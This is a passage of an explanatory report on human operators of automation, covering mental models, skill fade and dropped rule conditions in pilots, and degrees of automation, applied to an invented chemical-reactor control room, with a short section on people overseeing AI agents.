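Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis point out in *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control* that smallest sufficient models represent the understanding that perfect operators should have, but contain no information about how people could acquire it. Their work looks at how to split the teaching of such a model.

### Does knowing how a device works help?

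The formal methods assume a person who remembers everything and reasons without mistakes. In the 1980s, psychologists tested whether ordinary people do better with an explanation of how a device works than with a list of procedures.

Halasz and Moran (1983), in *Mental models and problem solving in using a calculator*, taught beginners to use a calculator that takes both numbers before the operation and stores them in a stack. Two groups learned step-by-step procedures for typical problems, and one of them also learned how the stack worked. Knowing about the stack made little difference on routine problems but helped on novel ones, because people could work out a new sequence of keys by thinking through what each key would do to the stack.

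Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, give more detailed figures. They had 40 people learn to operate a small panel of switches, buttons and lights to make one of the lights flash. Half were first told that the panel fired a weapon on the starship Enterprise, and studied a diagram in which energy flowed from a power switch through a booster to either of two accumulators, and from there to the weapon. The other half learned by rote. Both groups received identical training in 10 procedures, 2 for normal operation and 8 for malfunctions, and most people came back for a test a week later.

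| Measure | Learned the diagram first | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average training time per procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct after a week, normal operation | 98% | 91% |
| Correct after a week, malfunctions | 59% | 51% |
| Used a shorter procedure when one existed, after a week | 48% | 16% |

The percentages for normal operation and malfunctions are averages over the situations in each category. The gain in accuracy was 7 or 8 percentage points in both. The largest difference was in finding shorter procedures, which nobody had taught. Some of the taught procedures deliberately included unnecessary steps, which someone who understood the lights could skip.

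The improvement was also uneven, with significantly faster training on only 3 of the 10 procedures. Training time fell most for the first failures of an accumulator, where the operator had to switch to the other one. People with the diagram learned one of these procedures in 137 seconds on average, compared with 380 for the rote group.

In another malfunction, the weapon itself had failed, which people could have worked out from the lights. Yet 80 percent of the people with the diagram, and 90 percent of the others, tried the second accumulator, which could not help. After a week, the group with the diagram handled this malfunction correctly 11 percent of the time, against 21 percent for the rote group. Knowing how the device worked seems to have caused some mistakes. Failing to press the firing button made up 28 percent of the errors in the group with the diagram and 5 percent in the rote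 group. People who made this error had wrongly concluded that the device could not work. An operator who reasons from a model of the automation could wrongly give up on a batch for the same reason.

Everyone in that experiment had learned a procedure for each malfunction, so none of the malfunctions were novel. To find out whether people could work out the procedures themselves, Kieras and Bovair ran a second experiment with 10 people, 5 of whom learned the diagram. All 10 had to discover how to operate the panel while thinking aloud. In their first run through the malfunctions, those with the diagram averaged 9.2 control actions per malfunction, and the others averaged 23.1. On that run, more than half of the button presses by people without the diagram, such as presses of a firing button with the power off, made no sense given how the device worked.

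By its third run, the group without the diagram was down to 8.2 actions, about the same as the other group. Trial and error worked, but it took many attempts on a panel where wrong actions had no consequences, and operators cannot learn to run a reactor that way. Kieras (1985) later recalled in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment from Written Instructions* that people without the diagram also tended to see the device as capricious, and that some suspected the experimenter of tricking them.

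The better performance took more teaching time overall. The lesson on the device took 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds of training. Kieras described the two times as roughly the same, but by the 1983 figures the lesson took over six minutes more than it saved. The extra time may be worthwhile only if the operator will meet cases that the procedures do not cover.

### Which knowledge helps

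A third experiment in the series separated two things that the starship lesson had combined. One was the story, with its fictitious principles of physics. The other was how the controls and internal parts connected to each other. People received one, both or neither, and then had to work out how to operate the panel. The connections helped, while the story and the principles made no difference. From this, Kieras drew two criteria for teaching people how a device works:

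- The knowledge must be specific enough for them to infer the exact steps.
- Inferring the steps must be necessary, or at least better than learning them by rote.

A computer simulation shows that this may take little knowledge. The program had a description of the connections and about 50 rules for tracing a path from the power source to the part that needed power, setting the switches along the way. If the result was wrong, the program looked for the faulty part and tried another path. Kieras, in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, reports that the program also correctly predicted features of how long people paused between actions, on the assumption that they paused longer when they had more to infer.

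The criteria may explain why earlier researchers almost always failed to show that people learn a text editor better if they know how it works. Kieras suggests that the explanations people were given were not specific enough. For many commands, no explanation would have helped, because the programmer had chosen the keys arbitrarily.

General expertise is not a safe substitute for specific knowledge either. In another of his experiments, people with years of electronics experience tried to operate an unfamiliar medical stimulator but read hardly any of the instructions. Many plugged a lamp into the wrong socket and then spent a long time looking for the mistake.

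Morris and Rouse (1985) reported the result that is hardest to reconcile with the belief that knowing how a device works helps people operate it. In *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving in a process control task*, they had people run a simulated plant in which fluid flowed through a network of tanks. Participants had to keep up production while finding familiar and unfamiliar faults. All of them received basic instructions. One group received nothing more, another also received operating procedures, another principles about how the plant's variables affected each other, and another both. A written test at the end showed that the groups had learned different things. The groups with procedures controlled the plant more steadily, but the extra instruction did not improve production or help participants diagnose unfamiliar faults.

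This was much more like running a reactor than pressing buttons on a panel, and understanding ought to help most when faults are unfamiliar. One possible explanation is that the principles were too general for anyone to work out what to do from them, as Kieras's first criterion would predict, but this is an explanation after the fact. Another is that people running a changing process have too little time to reason from what they know, or need practice in using it.

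The experiments give no reason to expect device knowledge to help much in routine work. They suggest that it can help a good deal when people have to work out a new sequence of actions, if it links the controls to their effects. For the invented control room, this favours teaching operators what the controller does when the valve is fully open rather than the mathematics of feedback control. The evidence is modest because it comes from people who had only just learned a simple device. The parts of the panel either worked or did not, whereas heat in a reactor builds up gradually.

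### Where a state model stops being enough

Heymann and Degani's method needs a complete model of the machine, and the number of states grows quickly as components are added. Ten components with two positions each can produce 1,024 combinations. Even the invented controller has more than four states, because the valve can be fully open while the controller is on the back-up sensor. The table combines this with the ordinary back-up state, which is harmless for the two tasks above but might not be for a third. If an engineer leaves out a state that matters, a user model can pass the check and still be wrong for the real machine.

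The method also needs a list of tasks. Nobody can list all the ad hoc decisions in advance, so the best available substitute is a list of the actions operators can take. In the invented plant, these might be adding reactant, adding solvent, draining the vessel, changing the stirring speed and switching the controller to manual. The designer can then work out, for each action, whether its effect depends on what the controller is doing. An unforeseen rescue will probably combine some of these actions, but the list misses real improvisation, such as hosing down the outside of the vessel.

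A state model also describes what the controller is doing but not why. "At its limit" may mean that the batch is producing too much heat, that the cooling water is warm or that a filter has clogged, and an operator deciding whether to dump the batch needs to know which. Adding a state for each cause works only for causes that somebody has thought of. For the rest, operators depend on explanations given at the moment of decision. Hollnagel and Dekker would probably also object that a user model with states and transitions again treats the operator as a second machine. The objection is fair if a designer takes the smallest correct model as all that operators should know, but less convincing if the model is a minimum, because operators can't improvise well without knowing whether the controller has any cooling left.

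The analysis also cannot show that people have learned the model. Even experienced pilots have gaps in what they know about their autopilot's modes.

Working out what the operator must know is hardest for learned systems, such as a neural network trained on past batches or an AI agent, because they have no compact state model for an engineer to write down. Their output can depend on everything in their input and on a vast number of values set during training. One of the algorithms in Combéfis's thesis uses L*, a procedure that builds a state model by trying sequences of inputs and observing the responses. But L* is meant for machines that have a manageable number of states and respond consistently, and an AI agent may answer the same question differently the next time.

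Part of the method still applies to the ordinary software around the agent. Suppose the invented plant uses an agent to help with bad batches. The agent might be only giving advice, waiting for approval, or already working the valves, with or without live sensor readings. Engineers can list these states and the transitions between them. The operator must be able to tell the states apart, because "add solvent" may be a suggestion in one and a report that solvent is already being added in another. A model of these states does not cover whether adding solvent is a good idea.

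## Estimating what operators will forget or never learn

A designer who has correctly listed what operators must know still can't assume they will know it when a batch goes wrong. Three people at the invented control desk might all fail to realise that the cooling is about to reach its limit. A veteran ran the reactor by hand for years but hasn't had to think about cooling capacity since it was automated. A newer colleague never learned how much cooling a normal batch takes. The shift leader knows all of this but has just come back from a break and hasn't seen the valve gradually opening.

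Practice would help the veteran, but the newer colleague has nothing to practise yet and needs teaching. The shift leader needs a display of the trend or a few minutes to study the batch. If managers call all three problems "skill loss" and book everyone on the same refresher course, they would probably help only the veteran.

### How each loss comes about

People forget what they seldom use. Bainbridge compares the operator to someone who passed an exam in a school subject and has not thought about it since. The person may still have some of the knowledge but can't retrieve it quickly, so during a fault it is of little more use than if they had forgotten it.

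Physical skills fade too, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a beginner makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become a beginner again. That operator will also struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections.

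The newer colleague never had the practice and feedback that build knowledge of a process. Bainbridge expects people taught this knowledge as classroom theory, without suitable exercises, to understand little of it because they have no framework to fit it into. She also expects them to remember little of it, because they never learned to retrieve it as part of the task.

This loss can take years to show. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Suppose one in ten of the invented plant's operators leaves each year. After ten years, about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) of those who once ran the reactor by hand will remain. Rescues may go well for much of that time, so managers may wrongly conclude that the automation has done no harm.

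Operators need minutes to build up knowledge of the system's present state, and they can lose it within a single shift. According to Bainbridge, operators in control keep in mind the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, such as "this batch is running warm, so I'll hold back the next portion", rather than raw readings. Someone who suddenly takes over has none of this and has to act on very little information. That person can learn from training what to look for, but not what the batch has been doing for the past hour.

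To find out which loss led to a mistake, a supervisor can wait for a quiet day and show the operator the full record of a past batch. An operator who can explain a trend in the record but missed the same trend in a live batch probably lacked current information. One who can't explain it has either forgotten what it means or never learned, and the supervisor can often guess which from the operator's work history.

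### Why rarely met conditions drop out of a mental model

People can also use a rule every day and still forget part of it. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, gives an account of how this happens, based on the Boeing 737 autopilot. The autopilot has *modes*, each of which does one job, such as holding an altitude or climbing to a new one. Javaux needed 44 rules to describe how four of these modes switch on and off.

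The airline's operations manual was incomplete and in places wrong. Completing the list required a second manual, interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer, and several simulator sessions. Pilots may therefore lack some knowledge because nobody had written it down for them.

Javaux first tried to measure how complicated each rule is by the average number of conditions a pilot has to check to know whether it applies. If a rule has three conditions that must all hold, each as likely to be true as false, the pilot always checks the first, checks the second half of the time, and checks the third a quarter of the time, for an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 checks. The measure identified some rules that pilots find difficult, but Javaux judged that it could not explain what pilots do not know.

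He then distinguished two kinds of frequency. *Rule frequency* is how often a rule comes into play. *Conditional frequency* is how often a particular condition is true when the rule comes into play. For example, a pilot may use a rule on every flight and almost never see one of its conditions fail.

Javaux's clearest example is the altitude-hold button. Pressing it makes the aircraft level off unless the autopilot is already following the glide slope, a radio beam that leads down to the runway. Pilots use the button several times in a normal flight but seldom need it during the final descent. The exception therefore rarely applies, and Javaux argues that pilots end up remembering a shorter rule, that the button always makes the aircraft level off. When air traffic control asks them to level off during the final descent, they press it repeatedly without success.

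Routine experience does not correct this mistake. Every successful press is consistent with both the shorter rule and the full one, so a pilot with thousands of flights may be more confident in the wrong rule than a newcomer is.

When a whole rule rarely applies, Javaux expects people to remember it weakly and fill in the gaps from similar rules. His example is the go-around, in which pilots break off a landing and climb away. After most climbs, the autopilot levels off at the altitude the pilots have selected. In a go-around with both autopilot channels in use, it does so only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the trim of the tail is within certain limits. Go-arounds are rare, and both conditions usually hold when one happens, so some pilots assume that the ordinary rule applies. If either condition fails, the aircraft climbs through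 the selected altitude, and a pilot who trusts the ordinary rule may not check that it has leveled off.

### The 64-knot case

Javaux also describes aborted take-offs in this aircraft. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, behaves differently above and below a ground speed of 64 knots.

Above 64 knots, the autothrottle holds take-off thrust constant. Pulling the thrust levers back to idle cuts the thrust and disengages the autothrottle. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still increasing the thrust to its take-off value. Pulling the levers back does not disengage it, and if the pilot lets go, the levers move forward again. To cut the thrust, the pilot must first disengage the autothrottle on a separate panel and then pull the levers back.

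Airlines usually have pilots practice aborted takeoffs in the simulator near the highest speed at which they can still stop on the runway, because aborting is most dangerous then. The training therefore covers only situations in which pulling back the thrust levers is enough.

Javaux uses this case to show that the right action can depend on a condition the pilot must remember to check. He does not list it among his examples of dropped conditions, but his account of them fits it well. Pilots seldom abort a take-off, and when they practise it, the speed is always above 64 knots, so nothing in that practice would remind them that the speed matters. A training programme designed around the most dangerous version of a task can thus leave people unprepared for an easier version with a different procedure.

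The invented reactor has a similar rule: adding reactant by hand is safe only while the cooling controller is within its range. Suppose that each operator adds reactant 10 times a year, mostly in small amounts to ordinary batches, and that the controller is within range on 98 percent of these occasions. If the occasions are independent, an operator has about an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) of meeting no exception in a year, and about a 36 percent chance of meeting none in five years. Many operators would come to believe from their own experience that adding reactant is always safe.

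The account is plausible, but Javaux had not tested it thoroughly. He estimated the frequencies from interviews with instructors, a method he called inaccurate, and described his results as preliminary. He mostly explained gaps that others had already observed, which is easier than predicting new ones, especially with four mechanisms to choose from. But in several cases he predicted a difficulty that nobody had reported to him, and instructors then confirmed it.

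### What pilots know about their automation

Nadine Sarter and David Woods documented most of the gaps that Javaux set out to explain. Their *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) describes a survey sent to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 45 percent agreed that they still did not understand some modes and features of the flight management system, the computer that plans and steers the flight.

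Answers varied considerably with experience. Among pilots with fewer than 1,200 hours of airline flying on the aircraft, 28 percent disagreed with the statement, compared with 67 percent of those with more. Among pilots who had not previously worked in a computerised cockpit, 54 percent agreed, compared with 11 percent of those who had, although only 19 pilots had done so.

Only about 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those who had run into trouble may have been more willing to reply. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how many pilots have gaps in their knowledge. The incidents that respondents described are more useful because they show what those gaps are.

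Pilots sent in 28 reports of the autopilot changing mode without a command from them. Most often, it had stopped following the selected rate of climb or descent in order to protect the aircraft's speed. According to Javaux, this is one of the rare rules that some pilots do not know at all. In six reports, pilots described being unable to leave the approach mode. One crew tried to hold their altitude and turn away during the final descent, found that neither button worked, and eventually turned off all the automatic flight systems. This case closely matches the dropped condition in Javaux's altitude-hold example.

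Sarter and Woods also watched 10 crews learning to fly the aircraft in a simulator. From both studies, they concluded that pilots become proficient in standard operations through training and experience, but that even very experienced pilots have gaps in their understanding of how the system works. Pilots also had trouble following what the system was doing at a given moment, which Sarter and Woods blamed partly on displays that hide this. Pilots can therefore lack both general knowledge of the system and information about its current state, and a better manual would help only with the general knowledge.

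In a later study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested what airline pilots understood. They gave the pilots short descriptions of events in which properly working automation did something unexpected, and asked why it had happened. They analysed 178 questionnaires.

| Event to explain | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
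| The aircraft flew through the radio beam that it was meant to join | 83% |
| It kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | 49% |
| It did not turn straight after take-off | 48% |
| It did not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| It missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% |

The researchers suggest that pilots did best where the same problem arises in flying by hand. Anyone who approaches a radio beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will overshoot it. Comparison with manual flying doesn't help with the two events in the middle of the table, which depend on rules inside the autopilot. The two hardest events also depend on how the flight computer stores and processes data, most of which the pilot can't see.

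This suggests that people who know the task know part of what they need to know about the automation, and that they will lack the rest unless someone teaches them. The veteran at the invented reactor would probably guess that the automatic cooling can run out of water flow, because that also happens under manual control. But the veteran would not know from manual experience that the controller switches to a slower thermometer when the main sensor fails.

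Pilots' rank, years of flying, flight hours and experience with automation did not predict how well they explained the events, even though the captains had averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers about 2,100. If the main problem were forgetting or too little flying, at least one of these factors should have predicted how well they did. The result fits better with the explanation that many pilots never acquired the knowledge and that routine flying does not teach it.

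In Sarter and Woods's survey, pilots with more experience reported better understanding, but they were rating themselves. Most pilots in the later study also thought well of their knowledge, and fewer than 5 percent said they knew only a small amount about automation. The studies involved different pilots and questions, so they do not prove that experience raises confidence more than understanding. But they are a good reason not to estimate gaps in operators' knowledge by asking them how well they understand the system.

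### Which skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) ran the best-known test of airline pilots' skills after years of automation, reported in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours, in a full simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

The researchers tested manual control by having the pilots fly without the autopilot and, in some runs, also without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. They tested the thinking tasks by switching off the flight management computer, so pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and keep track of the route themselves. They also disabled the warnings that would normally identify a failed instrument, and then made instruments fail.

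All 16 pilots had received considerable training in flying on basic instruments and navigating by beacons. Only 2 still practised flying without the autopilot and flight director, even occasionally, and none practised navigating by beacons alone.

| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course during arrival, by hand and without the flight director | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude, same conditions | 5 of 48 assignments |
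| Keeping to the assigned speed, same conditions | 7 of 48 assignments |
| Setting the final approach course without the flight computer | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Finding the point at which to break off the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the published heading after breaking it off | 6 of 16 pilots |

Even with the autopilot on, pilots made 4 speed errors and 1 altitude error in 48 assignments, so flying by hand added fairly few. The main exception was breaking off an approach. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, pilots strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 assignments. Without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and climb away from the runway without any of the navigation errors the researchers counted.

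The pattern was similar when instruments failed. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong when the altimeter began to lag, but 5 did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all 5 left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. The pilots noticed problems well enough but were less good at diagnosing them and deciding what to do.

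The researchers concluded that manual control skills last reasonably well if people learned them thoroughly, whereas thinking skills fade without use. That is a reasonable reading, but they tested each pilot only once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group of similar pilots who had flown without automation. Some of the thinking tasks may be harder, in which case the same pilots might have made many of these mistakes 20 years earlier. The sample size is a smaller worry, since an outside expert quoted in Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) called 16 pilots reasonable given what such simulator studies cost.

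Casner and colleagues describe an older study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying at all for four months, and then tested them again. The pilots' manual control had held up surprisingly well, but their ability to remember procedures, picture the aircraft's position and do calculations had declined significantly. Because the researchers knew how well the pilots had flown beforehand, they could measure forgetting directly. But airline pilots keep watching the automation fly, and the 1971 study can't show how much skill that preserves.

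Casner and colleagues asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. When the flight computer was navigating, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight about 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in errors). Perhaps following the automation closely preserves navigation skills, or perhaps pilots who concentrate poorly do worse at everything. A correlation among 16 pilots can't show which explanation is right.

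Pilots may struggle to diagnose failures partly because they never learned how, rather than because they forgot. Those who at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner told Inside Science that pilots do not really learn how to plan an investigation of a fault. If he is right, practising a few familiar failures more often will not solve the problem, because the training never included the general method.

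These results suggest that veterans at the invented reactor could still control the temperature by hand, though somewhat roughly, and would have more trouble tracking how much heat a batch has yet to release. A manager who tests only manual control could therefore miss the greater weakness. Newer operators would have trouble with both, because the finding about hand control applies only to people who once mastered it.

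### Evidence from work with AI

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) argues that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It cites studies that report fading skills, weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance among people who use AI over long periods. As a position paper, it gathers evidence for a view and does not weigh all the studies on the question.

Some of this evidence is about effort and attention during a task, not lasting loss. The paper cites early findings that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between parts of the brain. This can suggest that they are putting less effort into the task, but it does not establish that they will later write worse without the model. The paper also relies on developers' own accounts of how hard it is to stay attentive while an AI agent writes code, which are good evidence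 that the work is tedious but weak evidence about skill.

To find out whether using AI erodes a skill people already had, researchers need to compare how well the same people work without AI before it is introduced and some months afterward. For doctors who use AI to find abnormalities in images, the relevant cases are those they examine without it. Other things, such as the workload or the difficulty of the cases, may also change over those months, so a similar group that did not receive AI makes the comparison much stronger.

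Studying learning requires a different design, in which researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn something new with or without AI and then test everyone without it. A lower score in the AI group would show that those beginners learned less in that session, but not that experienced people forget or that the beginners would never catch up. Anyone deciding whether to give operators an AI agent should check which of these questions a study answers before applying its numbers to a control room.

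The paper's strongest argument is that people lose track of the current state of the work. An agent can produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than a person can review them, and developers become "cognitively distant" from the code they have to check. They may assume that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Even an expert whose skills have not faded can lose track of an agent's work within an afternoon.

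AI agents also allow people to supervise work that they have never done. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a project manager who has an agent make technical design decisions. The manager can judge the schedule and the budget but lacks the engineering background to see whether the design is secure or easy to maintain. They add that once organisations automate junior jobs, people may lose the route to skills that take years to master. The paper offers guidance rather than measurements, but the mechanism is the one Bainbridge described, except that an experienced person can now also supervise work in a field where they are a complete beginner, on the same day.

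Knowledge of an agent may also go out of date. In Sarter and Woods's survey of airline pilots, 54 reports concerned the flight computer rejecting data that pilots had entered, largely because the three slightly different software versions in use required different formats. Similarly, an operator who has learned from experience where an AI agent tends to go wrong may have to learn this again after the supplier changes the model.

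### Lost skills that nobody needs

Some skills are no longer worth keeping. Few people need to know how to navigate by radio beacon if the aircraft always has a working computer, and an airline that kept teaching every old skill would have little time for new ones. A related objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* replies that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. That difference is real, but it does not show which skills people will still need, and the paper's general warning helps little in deciding.

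A better way to decide is to break the skill into parts and ask where each part would still be needed. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, all but one of the pilots could still tune the radio beacon, which a flight computer makes unnecessary. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which they also need to do when checking the computer's work. A manager who treated "beacon navigation" as a single obsolete skill would have dismissed both parts.

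The designer should therefore check the task table, which records what each task uses and teaches, to see whether any task that people keep depends on the knowledge. If one does, the knowledge still matters even though its original purpose has gone. If none does, the designer should consider what happens when the automation fails. People can safely lose the skill if the plant then stops by itself, if another reliable system takes over, or if there is enough time to look up the method or call someone who knows it.

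If the engineers at the invented reactor added an independent system that stops the feed and fully opens the cooling whenever the controller fails, operators might no longer need to hold the temperature by hand. They would still need to know how much cooling a normal batch takes, so only the skill of working the valve would become unnecessary.

Operators' opinions are a useful starting point for this decision but a poor way to settle it. In Sarter and Woods's survey, pilots sent in 14 reports about features they rarely used and did not understand, and commented that they did not think these features were critically important. They may have been right, but people judge importance partly from the situations they have met, and most pilots have not met the ones where these features might matter. Pilots also seldom have to leave the approach mode, but when they do, the aircraft is low and they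 have little time.

### Marking the items at risk

The following procedure takes the list of what operators must know and marks the items they are likely to lack. It needs no special tools, but someone who knows the automation well should take part.

1. *Write each item as a rule with all its conditions.* "Adding reactant is safe while the controller is within range" is an item, and "understands the cooling" is not. Mauro and colleagues suggest four things that pilots should understand about each mode, which also work for other automation: what it is controlling, which data it is using, what target it is pursuing, and what it will do when it reaches the target or fails to.
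2. *Remove what nobody needs.* An item stays if a remaining task depends on it, or if people would need it after a failure and could not get it in time.
3. *Estimate how often each operator uses the item.* Logs are better than impressions where they exist.
4. *Estimate how often each condition fails when the rule is in use.* A condition that almost never fails is at risk even if operators use the rule every day. Training records belong here too, since practice may cover only one side of the condition, as it did with take-offs above 64 knots.
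5. *Check whether operators see the result.* If they never find out whether they were right, frequent use will not teach them much.
6. *Find out who learned the item before automation took over the work.* For these people, the risk is forgetting. For everyone else, it is that they never learned it, and the number of such people grows every year.
7. *Mark anything that depends on the present state.* Compare the time that an operator needs to build up a picture of the situation with the time available before a decision.

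For the invented control room, the result might look like this.

| Item | How often one operator uses it | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| How much cooling a normal batch takes at each stage | Every shift before automation, hardly ever since | Veterans forget it; newer operators never learn it |
| Adding reactant is safe only while the controller is within range | 10 times a year, with an exception about once in five years | The condition drops out |
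| The back-up sensor registers a rise in temperature late | Once every few years | Most operators never learn it |
| How far the valve has opened during this batch | Only when a batch goes wrong | Current information is missing |
| What a failing batch looks like | Less than once a year | Veterans forget it; newer operators learn it slowly |

No study gives a general cut-off for how rarely operators can do a task before they lose the skill. For thinking tasks, a rough starting point is the four months in the 1971 experiment, which was long enough for trained pilots to decline significantly. An operator who meets a bad batch every 15 months is well past that. The cut-off doesn't apply to dropped conditions, because people can forget a condition even in a rule they used the same day.

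## Choosing how much of each task to automate

A designer who finds that operators will lack some piece of knowledge can automate part of a task, rather than automating all of it or giving all of it back. Rules for dividing whole tasks don't cover these intermediate settings. The invented cooling system could calculate when it will run short of water and leave the response to the operator, or it could respond by itself and report afterwards. An operator who later has to save the batch will be better prepared under some of these settings than others.

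### Four stages and the levels within each

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual way to describe how much of a task is automated. It divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation can do none, some or all of each stage. The stages are largely independent, so a hospital could automate a diagnosis completely and still leave the treatment to a doctor.

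Suppose that a batch in the invented control room starts to give off too much heat.

| Stage | The operator does it | Operator and automation share it | The automation does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads the temperature, water flow and valve position | The screen highlights readings outside their usual range | The screen shows only the readings that the program has selected |
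| Analysing it | Works out whether the cooling will reach its limit | The program plots the trend and the operator interprets it | The program announces that the cooling will reach its limit in 12 minutes |
| Choosing an action | Thinks of the options and picks one | The program recommends stopping the feed and the operator decides | The program decides to stop the feed |
| Carrying it out | Closes the feed valve by hand | The operator starts each step and the program completes it | The program closes the valve |

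The middle column includes a wide range of arrangements, especially at the choosing stage. The program might list several options, recommend one, act once the operator approves, or act unless the operator objects within two minutes. The last two differ when the operator is busy at the other end of the room. The feed then keeps running under the approval rule but stops after two minutes under the objection rule.

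The *degree of automation* rises when automation does more of a stage or also takes over later stages. This ranks only some systems against each other. A program that does all the analysis but makes none of the choices can't be ranked against one that does little analysis but makes some of the choices, because there is no common scale for analysis and choice.

### What happens when the automation stops

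In 1995, Mica Endsley and a colleague tested people who had been making navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. When the system failed, people with poorer *situation awareness* took longer to decide. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The amount of control people had kept affected how much awareness they lost. The researchers thought the main cause of the loss was the shift from working on the problem to watching the system's solution, which is the simplest form of the out-of-the-loop problem.

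A later experiment varied the settings much more finely. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley had 30 university students work with a simulation in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students earned rewards for removing boxes and were penalised for any that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to remove them all, so the students needed a strategy.

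The researchers compared ten settings, from manual control to full automation, which differed in how the student and the automation divided the work of monitoring the screen, generating strategies, selecting one and carrying it out. Each student did four 10-minute trials. In two of them, the automation handed over control three times at irregular intervals, for a minute each time. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while the student answered questions about the situation.

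| Setting | What the computer did | While it worked | After it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action support | Helped to carry out the person's choices | Students dealt with many boxes | Students recovered better than after queueing |
| Batch processing | Worked through a queue that the person had set up | Students dealt with many boxes | Students recovered slowly and dealt with fewer boxes |
| Automated decision making | Helped to generate strategies, then selected one and carried it out | Few boxes reached the centre | Students recovered slowly and dealt with fewer boxes |

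Action support and batch processing gave the person the same control over strategy, and both did well as long as nothing failed. With action support the person took part in each action, while with batch processing they queued actions in advance. Kaber and Endsley suggest that people who queue their work are thinking about later targets and lose track of the current situation. An operator of the invented reactor who programs six hours of cooling at the start of a shift may lose track in the same way, despite having made every decision.

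The awareness results are less favorable to keeping decisions with operators. Students understood their priorities and progress better when the computer selected the strategy or shared in selecting it. Endsley and Kaber also report lower workload at these settings in their fuller account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), so the students probably had more time to look at the screen. Performance was worse when person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone, so sharing a stage isn't necessarily a good compromise.

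### Pooling the experiments

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of this trade-off in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Under the lumberjack effect, a higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but leave people worse off when it fails. The name comes from the idea that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Three of the researchers had tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

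Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by performance, treating any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They then used Kendall's tau to calculate how closely the two rankings matched. Tau runs from −1 (every step up in automation came with lower performance) to +1 (every step up came with higher performance).

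| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these results. The two losses were statistically significant but less consistent, and the fall in workload narrowly missed significance. Five experiments found a loss of awareness, four found no effect, and two, including Endsley and Kaber's, found a gain.

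The researchers then looked at six experiments in which the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. They concluded that this move crosses the critical boundary. The researchers recommend that operators who may have to take over stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They also found no middle setting below which automation brings benefits without drawbacks.

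That −0.90 needs more caution than it usually gets. Judging by the results for the individual experiments, only two of the six seem to have measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from the same group in Berlin. In one, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the main task was to hold changing values on target. That task is fairly close to running a reactor, but two experiments from one group are weak evidence for a general boundary. The boundary also fits poorly with Endsley and Kaber's results, where the loss after a failure came from removing people from the action, and handing selection to the automation improved their understanding.

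A designer can reasonably treat the point where a program starts choosing actions as a warning to test how operators perform without it. The meta-analysis can't provide an estimate of how much worse they will do, because its method discards the size of every effect.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

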